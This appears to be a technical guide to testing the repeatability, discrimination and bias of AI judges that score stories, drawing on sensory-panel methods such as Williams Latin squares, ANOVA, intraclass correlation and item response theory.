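More training usually helps human assessors, but there is little evidence for a particular number of hours. Turek had the same 11 assessors rank ten strengths of n-butanol after a first training stage of 20 hours and again after a second stage of 60 hours. Their precision improved, but no comparison group skipped the second stage, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken the test before.

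For an AI judge, the nearest equivalents of training hours are the number of scored examples and the length of the rubric. The long descriptions in the counseling study barely helped, so more may not be better. A developer can test this by adding examples a few at a time and checking the judge on separate stories after each addition.

### The qualifying test

After four months of practice, Delompré and colleagues tested whether their assessors were ready. Each assessor scored three products similar to those in the study, three times each, under the same conditions as the real sessions. The researchers checked discrimination, repeatability and agreement using analysis of variance, which separates differences between products from differences between and within assessors. Sixteen of the 23 assessors did well enough to continue. The other seven had passed the earlier tests of taste and smell,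 so normal senses and practice were not enough to make them reliable.

Many panels never report such a test. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* covered 179 panels in papers from a single year. Only about 12% of the papers validated the panel's training, and about 20% stated how long the initial training took.

A qualifying test for an AI judge needs stories that the developer has not used for anything else, such as writing the rubric, choosing the examples or fine-tuning. *Suspending continual feedback and its effect on panel performance* (Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, 2003) describes a similar test for wine panels, in which assessors in training periodically scored five unfamiliar wines with the feedback turned off.

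Hallmen and André's results show why the stories must be new. On 30 pilot conversations, they added an instruction to use the whole scale and to distinguish between the qualities. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' ratings rose from .35 to .53 for coherence, and from .30 to .48 for mirroring (restating what the other person said or felt). On all 195 conversations, the gain for coherence was only .04, and the correlation for mirroring fell from .33 to .29. A developer who had stopped after the pilot would have reported a large improvement that was mostly luck. The risk grows with every prompt the developer tries on the same stories, because the best of twenty results will look good even if all twenty prompts are equally accurate.

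Material from a different source makes the test harder. Hallmen and André held back one whole set of conversations at a time, so a system fitted on doctors' consultations had to predict ratings of parent-teacher meetings. If a story judge will have to score both crime and literary fiction, the equivalent would be to develop it on crime fiction and test it on both.

Whether an assessor passes should depend on the same three properties as for the supplement panel, and on how far its scores are from the human scores. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

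### Where the training is kept

Human assessors carry what they learn from one session to the next, though they may slowly forget it. A prompted judge starts every call from the same weights and prompt, so scoring a thousand stories gives it no practice. Developers can train it only by changing the prompt or the weights. If a developer corrects how it judges suspense in one conversation, the correction won't carry over to the next unless the developer adds it to the prompt.

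An AI judge is in some ways easier to manage than a human panel. A developer can copy its prompt exactly, compare two versions on the same stories, and return to the old one if the new one is worse, while a panel leader can't undo a bad training session.

An AI judge lacks some of what makes training work for human assessors. Hallmen and André point out that rating forms are written for people who have had a calibration session and can consult a manual, whereas their judges had a single prompt and no calibration. Human assessors can also tell the panel leader that two words on the list seem to mean the same thing. A judge asked only for scores will score both, and the developer has to find the overlap in the data.

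Training done by fine-tuning is lost if the provider withdraws the model, while training written into a prompt can be reused with the next model. The new model may respond to the prompt differently, so the qualifying test has to be repeated.

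## Designing the test of the judges

ISO describes two ways to test a descriptive panel. In a dedicated test, the panel leader chooses samples that differ and has the assessors score them solely to measure the assessors' performance. In routine monitoring, the leader analyses existing scores from the panel's ordinary work. ISO prefers the dedicated test for certifying assessors and checking that training worked, and recommends repeating it when a certificate needs renewing. Routine monitoring needs no extra tasting, but the results can be hard to interpret because nobody picked the products to differ.

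The developer of an AI judge can run a dedicated test or monitor the judge routinely. In a dedicated test, the judge scores new stories that a human panel has already scored. Routine monitoring uses the scores the judge gives in daily use. Those records normally hold only one score per story, so to measure repeatability the developer would also have to send a random share of the stories to the judge twice.

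### Why the items must differ

For each attribute in a dedicated test, ISO recommends including at least two samples that are expected to differ significantly. Without such a difference, the correlation between judges' scores can be misleading. Suppose four stories are equally vivid. One judge's average scores for them are 5.2, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and another's are 4.9, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.0. The judges never differ by more than 0.3 points, yet the correlation between their scores is −0.8, which looks like strong disagreement. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and these scores vary only by chance.

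For the same reason, ISO recommends that routine monitoring check assessors only on attributes where the panel as a whole found significant differences between products. If the panel found none, the products may be alike or the panel may be unable to tell them apart. The panel leader has to try a more varied set of products to find out which.

The choice of test items can also change the reliability figure for the same judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong, and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.01 when all the answers came from one level of quality and 0.68 when they covered nearly the whole range. A developer could make a judge look better by testing it on very good and very bad stories. ISO's safeguard is to use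 samples that cover a similar range to the products the panel normally scores.

Every sample also needs the same number of replicates, because otherwise some averages are more precise than others. ISO sets no fixed size for the test but gives the example of two or three replicates of three or four samples. That gives each assessor between 6 and 12 portions, spread over several sessions if necessary, because people's senses tire. However, ISO warns that with fewer than six samples, as in this example, an assessor's correlation with the panel can reach 0.7 by chance.

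An AI judge doesn't tire, so a developer can test it on as many items as the budget for calls allows, usually many more than a human panel could score. Extra items are usually more useful than extra replicates. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) attempted 192,000 calls but used only 20 texts. They based their margins of error on the 20 texts, because thousands of repeated scores for one text give no information about how the judge would score another.

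### The order of tasting

A sample's score can depend on what the assessor tasted just before it, which sensory scientists call a carry-over effect. It can also depend on how many samples came earlier. *Demographic and design effects on beef sensory scores*, a study of Korean and Australian consumers, distinguishes these two effects and notes that several researchers recommend Latin squares to limit them. In a Latin square, every sample appears once in each row and once in each column. ISO recommends a special kind, the Williams Latin square, when it expects carry-over. For four assessors and four samples, one session looks like this:

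| Assessor | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Each sample takes each position once. Each sample also comes directly after every other sample once, which an ordinary Latin square doesn't guarantee. In *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, Williams (1949) showed that an even number of samples, n, needs n different orders, while an odd number needs 2n, so five samples need ten orders. In *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*, MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989) applied these squares to tests in which people taste a series of samples.

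The alternative is to give every assessor the same order, and each design protects something different. Suppose sample A is so bitter that the next sample scores one point too low. If all four assessors taste A, B, C, D, the panel's average for B is one point too low, while those for C and D are correct. With the Williams square, B, C and D each follow A once, so each average falls by only a quarter of a point and the differences among those three remain correct.

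The assessors, however, now seem to disagree, even though all four may have identical palates. Assessor 1 marks B down, assessor 2 marks C down, assessor 3 marks D down, and assessor 4, who tastes A last, marks nothing down. ISO therefore offers the same-order design for tests meant mainly to compare assessors, since everyone then does the same task. The Williams square is better for estimating the samples' averages.

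### One item per call

A developer can avoid this trade-off by having the judge score each story in a separate call, with nothing from earlier calls in its context (the text the model reads before it answers), so that earlier stories can't affect the score. Many developers instead save money by putting a batch of items in one prompt, which makes the scores depend on one another.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much a model's judgment of an item depends on the other items in its batch. Five small open models judged the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions on two tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. One model marked a student's answer correct when it saw the answer alone, only partly correct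 in two batches, and correct again in a third.

The effect was smaller when the task was easy or the models were larger. Reshuffling changed fewer than 4% of decisions about whether a review was favourable. In four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6–15% of the harm and grading decisions. An ordinary accuracy check would not have detected most of these changes, because batching barely affected how well the scores separated the items people had labelled positive from the rest.

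Judging each story in a separate call prevents its score from depending on which other stories are in the test, but it doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When the single-item verdict disagreed with the majority verdict from 15 batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

A judge shouldn't see earlier scores either. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models rate texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note giving a "prior score" that was actually a random number below 4. The note clearly lowered the average rating for seven of them, by as much as 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a follow-up with one model on one task, a warning to disregard the note didn't help. Asking a judge to score a story again in the same conversation doesn't produce a proper replicate, because the judge can read its first score.

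Separate calls need not cost much more. Many AI services offer prompt caching, which stores the work of processing the instructions and charges less for using them again. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as

separate calls: cS + L

batches of k items, without caching: S/k + L,

where S is the length of the instructions, L the length of the item and c the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. With instructions of 1,500 tokens, a story of 2,500 tokens and c = 0.1, a separate call costs as much as 2,650 ordinary tokens, compared with 2,560 per story in a batch of 25. Without caching it would cost 4,000. The instructions must come before the story, and some services cache only long instructions.

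The same argument applies to attributes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that scoring each attribute of an essay in a separate call roughly halved a measure of the halo effect. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching lowered agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings.

When items have to share a prompt, as they sometimes do in listwise judging, a single judge can take every row of the Williams square, each in a fresh call. That would be too much for a human assessor in one session. All the judges then do the same tasks, and every item still appears in every position. However, the square balances only the item directly before each one, while a model processes everything earlier in the prompt. Williams also describes designs that balance all the preceding items, which need 12 orders for four items. Even these can't remove the effect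 of which items share the prompt. When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52–60% of the changes between batches remained.

### What counts as a replicate

A replicate has to repeat the same conditions, and for an AI judge this depends on what changes between calls.

| What changes between calls | What the variation in scores measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing, except that the model writes a fresh reply | Repeatability |
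| The seed, a number that starts the sequence of random draws | Repeatability |
| The day, within about a week, with the same model version and settings | Repeatability, unless the provider has changed the service |
| The wording of the prompt or the order of the rubric | Reproducibility across prompts |
| The model or its version | Reproducibility across judges |
| The month or the season | Reproducibility over time |

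A call is fresh only if response caching is off. Response caching stores the model's reply and returns it when the same prompt is sent again, so a thousand "replicates" may be copies of one score. Prompt caching is harmless because the model still writes a new reply.

Fixing the seed can hide variation in a similar way, so the developer should change it between runs or leave it unset. Some services give varying results even at a temperature of zero, where the seed shouldn't matter. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marked 15 answers from the Thai bar exam with three different seeds at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha for each model's agreement with itself was .998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, .945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and .877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

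The test should use the same temperature as normal use, because that setting can cause much of the variation in a judge's scores. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. A comparison with a smaller run at temperature 0 showed that the higher temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variation between replicates, depending on the judge.

Three replicates seem to be enough to estimate a judge's overall consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that increasing the number of runs from three to as many as five made no significant difference to judges' agreement with themselves. Three scores give only a rough idea of how much the judge varies on a single story, but the developer can pool the results across stories. With 24 stories and three replicates of each, the pooled standard deviation has a 95% margin of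 error of about 20%, if the variation is similar across stories.

Paraphrasing the prompt tests whether the judges' scores depend on its wording, which repeating the same prompt can't do. Sunkavalli ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient under the original rubric and again under a paraphrase. The ranking stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

The test should pair every prompt wording with every item. A rebuilt version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of judges' sensitivity to prompts, instead rotated the wordings through the items in a fixed cycle. The correct and incorrect answers also alternated, and because the two patterns coincided, some wordings appeared mostly with one kind of answer. A judge that always gave the same verdict would have seemed to respond strongly to the wording.

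### How to spend the calls

Repeated calls, extra wordings and extra models all compete for the same budget. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to compare them using generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. If a score is the average over q prompts, m models and r runs of each combination, then

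error = V(prompt)/q + V(model)/m + V(both)/(qm) + V(run)/(qmr)

reliability = V(item) / (V(item) + error).

V(item) is the real variation between items. V(prompt) and V(model) measure how much prompts and models change the differences between items, and V(both) measures changes specific to a particular combination of prompt and model. V(run) is the variation between repeated calls, and it is the only term that more runs shrink.

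Kishore illustrates this with made-up data in which V(item) is 1.089 and the four error terms are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. One call per item gives a reliability of .74, and five calls with the same prompt and model raise it only to .78. Four calls, using two prompts with each of two models, raise it to .88.

The real numbers will differ between tasks, but Sunkavalli's essay data support the same conclusion. Differences between models in how they ranked particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the total variation, and repeated calls for 7.8%. A developer who wants a dependable score will therefore usually gain more from adding a model or a wording than from adding a fourth replicate. A test still needs some replicates to distinguish an effect of the wording from random variation.

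### Order bias

A pairwise judge needs to evaluate each pair in both orders, AB and BA, which is the Williams square for two items. Norman and colleagues used both orders in the study that found Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be consistent but biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from nine providers' models. In the repeated runs, the judges compared each pair three to five times in each order, with response caching off.

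Order bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the answer shown first. Across the 21 judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen. Yet Qwen had the highest test-retest reliability (agreement with itself across runs) of any judge that took both tests, at .992.

Replicates in one order can't reveal this fault, because the bias is the same every time. Let d be how much better the judge finds A than B, b the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first, and e a random error that differs from run to run. The judge's preference for the first answer is

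order AB: d + b + e

order BA: −d + b + e.

A judge's score for the first item over the second depends on its preference for A over B (d), its bias toward the first position (b) and random error. Reversing the order changes the sign of d but not of b. Subtracting one AB run from another cancels d and b, leaving only the difference between their errors. Averaging an AB run and a BA run cancels d and leaves b plus some error. If d is 1, b is 2 and the errors are negligible, the judge picks A every time in the order AB and B every time in the order BA. A hundred runs in either order alone would look perfectly reliable despite the position bias.

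The overall order bias can also hide problems with particular pairs, because verdicts that switch towards the first answer and verdicts that switch towards the second cancel in the average. MiniMax M2.7 had an order bias of only 0.020, yet its verdict changed on 18.1% of pairs when the order changed. Some of those changes were probably random, since its test-retest reliability was a fairly low .888. A developer should therefore compare how often verdicts change when the order is swapped with how often they change when the same order is repeated.

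Most judges changed their verdicts more often on harder pairs. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs in a set of everyday conversations and 38.0% in a harder set with objectively correct answers, though Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell slightly, from 3.8% to 2.2%. So the test pairs should be about as difficult as those the judge will evaluate in use. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering may have different biases.

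Under the recommended protocol, a judge with test-retest reliability above 0.95 counts as sound only if its order bias is below 0.10. This limit is lenient, since a judge just under it could choose the first answer almost 60% of the time. The protocol also includes agreement corrected for chance.

Pointwise judges also need this kind of check, because the order of the score levels in a rubric can shift the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports that averaging over just a few random orders reduces the resulting error for most models.

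### Replies without a score

Human assessors rarely hand in unreadable score sheets, but AI judges often fail to return a usable score. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) attributes such failures to output in the wrong format, repetition that continues until the reply is cut off, and refusals. Some replies were correctly formatted but had no content, which is harder for a program to detect.

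These failures can cluster in particular items. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against lists of ten points, and 30 of its replies were unusable. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions had no usable replies. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the remaining 180 answers. Across all 210 answers, accuracy was 85.2% when unusable replies were treated as fails and 79.5% when they were counted as wrong decisions.

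Judges also differ in how often they fail to answer. In *JudgeSense*, one judge refused a quarter of the items in one task, and another refused none of them. Kapetanovic and colleagues had each judge score every text under three conditions. Llama-3.2-3B failed to give all three scores for 27.4% of the texts, while GPT-4.1 gave all three for every text. Comparing judges only on the items each of them answered could favour one that skips the difficult stories.

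Kishore found that removing 3% of the scores at random hardly changed the estimated sources of variation. This gives little reassurance when scores aren't missing at random. The developer should save every raw reply, record why any failed, and decide before the test whether to retry and how to count scores that are still missing. Retrying until a score appears, without recording the failures, would make an unreliable judge look reliable.

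### A test plan for a small team

Suppose a small team is choosing one of three models to score short stories on vividness, suspense, inner life, figurative language and surprise, and to pick the better of two stories. The numbers here are illustrative, and no published study has tested this exact plan.

The team first collects 24 stories that it hasn't used to develop the prompt. A trained human panel scores them. The team then checks that each attribute has at least six low-scoring and six high-scoring stories, within the range the team expects in normal use. For the pairwise test, it picks 40 pairs of stories of similar quality.

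| Part of the test | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, three replicates | 24 stories × 5 attributes × 3 models × 3 | 1,080 |
| Paraphrased prompt | 24 × 5 × 3 | 360 |
| Score levels in reverse order | 24 × 5 × 3 | 360 |
| Original prompt a week later | 24 × 5 × 3 | 360 |
| Pairs in both orders, three replicates | 40 pairs × 2 orders × 3 models × 3 | 720 |
| **Total** | | **2,880** |

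Each call scores one attribute of one story, or compares one pair, in a fresh context with response caching off. The team runs the replicates in three rounds, each covering all the stories in a new random order. Otherwise, three calls in a row for the same story might all reach the server under the same load, which can affect the scores even at temperature 0. The team records the model version, settings and time of every call.

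Testing one paraphrase can show that wording matters, but not how much scores vary across all reasonable wordings. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases to measure that, so the team could add more for the model it prefers, at 120 calls each. Forty pairs are enough to detect a large order bias but not a small one. If reversing the order changes a judge's verdict on eight pairs, and the judge always favours the story shown first, its order bias is 0.10. If the direction of each change were random, all eight would favour the same position less than 1% of the time.

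The whole test uses about 13 million input tokens without prompt caching, given the 1,500-token instructions and 2,500-token stories from the earlier example. The models in Norman and colleagues' study cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026, so the input would cost about $2 to $67. Output costs extra, and more so if the models reason first. The human scores are likely to be the larger expense, because eight assessors who spend 15 minutes on each story need 48 hours in total.

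A team testing only one model needs 960 calls, or 720 if it doesn't use pairwise verdicts. If that is still too many, dropping to two replicates saves another 120 calls and loses less information than cutting stories.

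## Measuring repeatability and discrimination

Once a judge has scored each story at least twice, a single calculation shows both how closely its scores repeat and how well it distinguishes the stories. For this, sensory scientists run a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) separately for each assessor and attribute. It compares the differences between items with the differences between repeated scores of the same item.

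In this invented example, four AI judges each score four stories twice for vividness, from 0 to 10.

| Judge | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 |
| J2 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 7 |
| J3 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 |
| J4 | 8, 7 | 6, 7 | 5, 4 | 3, 4 |

### Splitting the variation

J1's scores average 2.5 for S1 and 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 for the other three stories, for an overall average of 5.5. Its first score for S1 was 2, which is 3.5 points below its overall average. Three of those points are the gap between J1's average for S1 and its overall average. The other half point is the gap between this score and J1's average for S1.

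Every score splits in this way. If each story has k replicates, squaring the gaps and adding them up over all the scores gives

Σ(score − overall average)² = k Σ(story average − overall average)² + Σ(score − story average)².

No other terms appear, because the gaps between a story's scores and their average always add up to zero. For J1 the total is 42, of which 40 comes from differences between stories and 2 from differences between replicates.

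These sums grow with the amount of data, so the next step divides each by its degrees of freedom, the number of gaps that can vary independently. Four story averages have three, because any three of their gaps determine the fourth. Each pair of replicates has one, which makes four in all. For n stories,

mean square between stories = k Σ(story average − overall average)² / (n − 1)

mean square error (MSE) = Σ(score − story average)² / (n(k − 1))

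F = mean square between stories / MSE.

For J1 these are 40/3 = 13.3, 2/4 = 0.50 and 13.3/0.50 = 26.7.

A lower MSE means the judge's scores are more repeatable. The square root of the MSE estimates the standard deviation of the judge's repeated scores for one story, which is 0.71 points for J1.

F measures how well a judge discriminates between stories. Average scores differ a little by chance even when the judge can't tell the stories apart. Let V(error) be the variance of repeated scores for one story, and V(story) the variance of the judge's long-run averages across stories. The mean square between stories estimates V(error) + k·V(story), while the MSE estimates V(error) alone. If the judge doesn't distinguish the stories, V(story) is zero and the two mean squares should be about equal. With three and four degrees of freedom, chance would then produce an F above 6.59 only 5% of the time.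 The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an F at least as large as the one observed.

| Judge | Story averages | MSE | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 0.50 | 26.7 | .004 |
| J2 | 5.0, 5.5, 6.0, 6.5 | 0.25 | 3.3 | .14 |
| J3 | 1.0, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 0.375 | 30.6 | .003 |
| J4 | 7.5, 6.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 0.50 | 13.3 | .015 |

J2 repeats its scores best but discriminates worst. Anyone who chose a judge by MSE alone would pick J2, the only one of the four that fails the F test. *Flavor Wheel Construction and Sensory Profile Description of Human Milk*, a study of a trained panel, recommends reading MSE together with F, because a small MSE may just mean that the panel failed to tell the samples apart.

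J2 may still be able to judge vividness, despite failing the test. Its averages rise in the same order as J1's but span only 1.5 points, and eight scores are too few to establish such small differences. If a third replicate of each story left the averages and the MSE unchanged, F would rise to 5.0. The MSE would then have eight degrees of freedom, so the critical value would fall to 4.07 and J2 would pass.

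J3 has the highest F, although it scores the stories almost two points lower than J1 on average. J4 also passes, although it ranks the stories in the opposite order to the other three. The ANOVA compares each judge only with itself, so it can't detect either problem. The German Agricultural Society (DLG)'s *Expert report 02/2020* cautions against confusing repeatability with trueness, which is closeness to the true value. *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives* (López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues, 2019) follows earlier work in calling panelists reliable only if they discriminate between samples, repeat their own scores and agree with the rest of the panel.

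### Reading the F test

A low F can come from the items as well as the scorer. The olive panel's 14 experienced members scored eight samples on 33 attributes in three sessions. As a group, they could distinguish the samples on only 12 attributes, such as firmness and saltiness. Some of the others were barely noticeable in any of the olives. In the human milk study, F was relatively low for aromas, probably because the milk's smell is faint and the samples differed little. A judge can likewise get a low F for figurative language because all the test stories are plainly written.

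Running many tests also produces some passes by luck. A team that tests three models on five attributes runs 15 F tests. If none of the models could discriminate on any attribute, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one pass at the 5% level would be 54%.

The p-values also assume that the errors are independent, roughly bell-shaped, and about equally large for every story. AI judges can easily violate the last assumption. A judge might give an excellent story 10 every time but vary between 4 and 7 on a mediocre one, so its MSE would describe neither story's variation well. Listing each story's standard deviation beside the MSE shows whether a few stories account for most of the variation.

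### Plotting p against MSE

A panel leader with 12 assessors and 20 attributes has 240 of these results to read. In the European Sensory Network's *Efficient application of panel monitoring can improve the value* (2008), the sensory scientist Ciarán Forde recommends plotting them with the p-value on the horizontal axis and the MSE on the vertical. Each point is one assessor's result for one attribute.

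The software company Compusense offers two versions of the p vs MSE graph. In *Descriptive Analysis Workbook p vs MSE (Attribute)*, each graph covers one attribute and has a point for every assessor, which shows who is struggling with that attribute. In *Descriptive Analysis Workbook p vs MSE (Panelist)*, each graph covers one assessor and has a point for every attribute. Both need replicates, because MSE can't be calculated from a single score per item.

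| Position on the plot | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bottom left: low p, low MSE | The scorer repeats closely and tells the items apart |
| Bottom right: high p, low MSE | The scorer repeats closely but gives the items similar scores |
| Top left: low p, high MSE | The scores are noisy, but the differences between items are large enough to show |
| Top right: high p, high MSE | The scores are noisy and don't tell the items apart |

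In the vividness example, J1, J3 and J4 are on the left and J2 is at the bottom right. The usual cutoff for p is .05. MSE has no universal cutoff because it depends on the scale. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the MSE by 100 but leaves F and p unchanged. The plot should therefore include only judges that use the same scale.

Tomic, Nilsen and colleagues (2007), in *Visualization of sensory profiling data for performance monitoring*, argue that simple plots let a panel leader with little knowledge of statistics find individual problems and direct training at them. The free program PanelCheck draws these plots. Elgaard and colleagues also used it to get the F and MSE values for comparing their two beer panels.

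AI judges usually score many more items than people do, so the plot needs a small change. With 24 stories and three replicates, almost any usable judge will have a p-value close to zero, and the points will pile up at the left edge. Plotting F instead of p, or plotting p on a logarithmic scale, spreads them out.

Panel leaders can also divide a panel's total error by assessor to see who contributes most. In *Performance of an Expert Sensory Panel and Instrumental Measures*, four experts twice scored the firmness of pears from a breeding programme. Their squared differences between replicates added up to about 205, of which expert B contributed 68.5 and expert D 36.5. Calculating the same sum for an AI judge by story or by attribute would show where its repeated scores differ most.

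### Intraclass correlation

F grows with the number of replicates, so it can't be compared directly between studies that used different numbers. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) removes this dependence by estimating the share of the variation in single scores that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V(story) / (V(story) + V(error)).

*Metric Match* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest version, which uses the two mean squares:

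ICC = (mean square between stories − MSE) / (mean square between stories + (k − 1) × MSE).

Dividing the top and bottom by the MSE turns this into (F − 1)/(F + k − 1), which gives .93 for J1, .54 for J2, .94 for J3 and .86 for J4. By this estimate, nearly half the variation in J2's single scores is noise, even though its scores repeat most closely of the four.

A judge can pass the F test and still have a low ICC. With 24 stories and three replicates, the 5% critical value of F is about 1.8. A judge that only just passed would have an ICC of about .2, so about 80% of the variation in its single scores would be noise.

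Averaging k replicates reduces noise, raising the ICC from r for a single score to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for the average. For J2, averaging two replicates raises it from .54 to .70. The formula also applies to scores from different people, although the ICC then measures how closely they agree. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professional designers rated the appearance of user interfaces. The ICC of a single designer's rating was between .33 and .43, depending on the attribute, and averaging three ratings raised it to between .60 and .69, as the formula predicts.

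Among other versions of the ICC, ICC(2,1) counts a general shift in scores from one run to the next as error, while ICC(3,1) ignores it. Independent calls to an unchanged judge should produce no lasting shift, so the versions should give similar results. They can differ considerably when the "replicates" come from different prompts or people.

An ICC can be high even when a judge rarely gives exactly the same score twice. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three fine-tuned models marked photographed exam answers five times. Their ICCs ranged from .79 to .87, but they repeated their marks exactly for only 36% to 50% of the criteria. Most changes must have been small, since the typical standard deviation was about 0.3 marks. Such changes barely affect an average over many answers, but they could decide whether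 a borderline student passes.

The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models score each response 50 times and found ICCs of .58 for GPT-4o-mini and .77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The standard deviation of repeated scores was about 0.60 points on a ten-point scale, smaller than J1's 0.71. J1's ICC is higher because its stories range from 2.5 to 8.5, while Yagubyan's responses were nearly all excellent. A judge's ICC should therefore be reported with its MSE and the range of the test items. The MSE gives the likely error in points, and the ICC shows whether that error is small enough for the judge to distinguish those items.

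### When every replicate is identical

Suppose a fifth judge, J5, gives the stories 3, 5, 5 and 8 on the first run and the same scores on the second. Its MSE, the denominator of F, is zero, so F is undefined, but its ICC is a perfect 1. If J5 had given every story a 5 both times, both mean squares would be zero, and the ICC would be undefined too.

Judges at temperature 0 often give nearly identical scores when they rate the same answers again. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored other models' answers for signs of harmful aims three times at that setting. It gave 94% of the answers the same score all three times, and its ICC was .977. In a pilot for Zhu's study, a judge scored 20 short answers twice and gave each the same score both times. Zhu points out that the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would be the same whether the judge was good or bad.

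More replicates won't help if nothing changes between them. Raising the temperature creates variation, but the replicates then measure the evaluator at a setting the developer doesn't intend to use. Zhu recommends changing the wording of the scoring instruction while keeping the criteria and the items the same.

Suppose J5 scores the stories 4, 5, 7 and 8 under a paraphrased prompt. Treating the two wordings as replicates gives the pairs (3, 4), (5, 5), (5, 7) and (8, 8). The MSE is now 0.625 and F is 11.4, so J5 discriminates between the stories despite the new wording. This MSE measures reproducibility across prompts and shouldn't appear in the same column as J1's.

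A two-way ANOVA separates a general shift in scores between prompt wordings from differences in how the wording affects each story, which a one-way ANOVA combines. J5's average is 5.25 with the original prompt and 6 with the paraphrase. This general shift accounts for 1.125 of the 2.5 in squared gaps between the wordings, and the other 1.375 comes from the paraphrase affecting some stories more than others. The general shift matters if stories need a 6 to be accepted, but not if a developer only wants to rank them.

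Testing several prompts is useful even to a developer who will only use one, because that prompt was usually one of several that would have seemed equally sensible, and its quirks affect every score. In Kishore's made-up data, the scores from each combination of prompt and model were almost perfectly consistent over five runs, with Krippendorff's alphas of .91 to .94, but the reliability of a single score was only .74.

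Two or three wordings give only a rough estimate of reliability. Zhu simulated 200 studies, each with 210 answers and three wordings, of a judge that always gave an answer the same score under the same wording. The reliability coefficient averaged .865, but the middle 90% of the studies ranged from .667 to .988, so a single study of that size could have made the same judge look mediocre or nearly perfect.

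### The item-response approach

Choi, Park and colleagues take the idea further in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They tested seven judges at temperature 0, using four versions of each prompt in place of replicates: the original, one with typing errors, one with inserted line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. They treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test, so they measure sensitivity to much smaller changes than those Zhu proposes.

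Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the properties of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the texts or images take the place of the students, and the versions of the prompt take the place of the questions. The probability that prompt p gives item j a score of at least s is

P(score ≥ s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(p) × (θ(j) − β(p, s)))).

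θ(j) is the item's quality as the judge perceives it, and all versions of the prompt share it. β(p, s) is the quality at which an item has an even chance of scoring s or more. α(p) is the prompt's discrimination, meaning how sharply that chance rises with quality. If α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, an item with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typing error raised the threshold to 1, the chance would drop to 50%.

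Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fitted model. The first, marginal reliability, is the variance of the items' estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. It resembles an ICC, and they require at least 0.7. For the second, prompt consistency, they measure how much quality varies among items that received the same score and compare this across the four versions of the prompt. They accept a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10.

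No judge met both limits on every attribute. For summary fluency, GPT-4o's coefficient of variation was 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.60. For dialogue understandability, all seven judges had marginal reliabilities between .34 and .53. That attribute allowed only two answers, which limits how much information a score can carry. In a follow-up on other dialogue attributes, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale usually raised reliability, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

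The judges were least consistent on images, where every judge failed to meet the consistency limit on every attribute, with coefficients from 0.16 to 1.32. Marginal reliability was still .80 or higher, so the estimated differences between images were large compared with their uncertainty.

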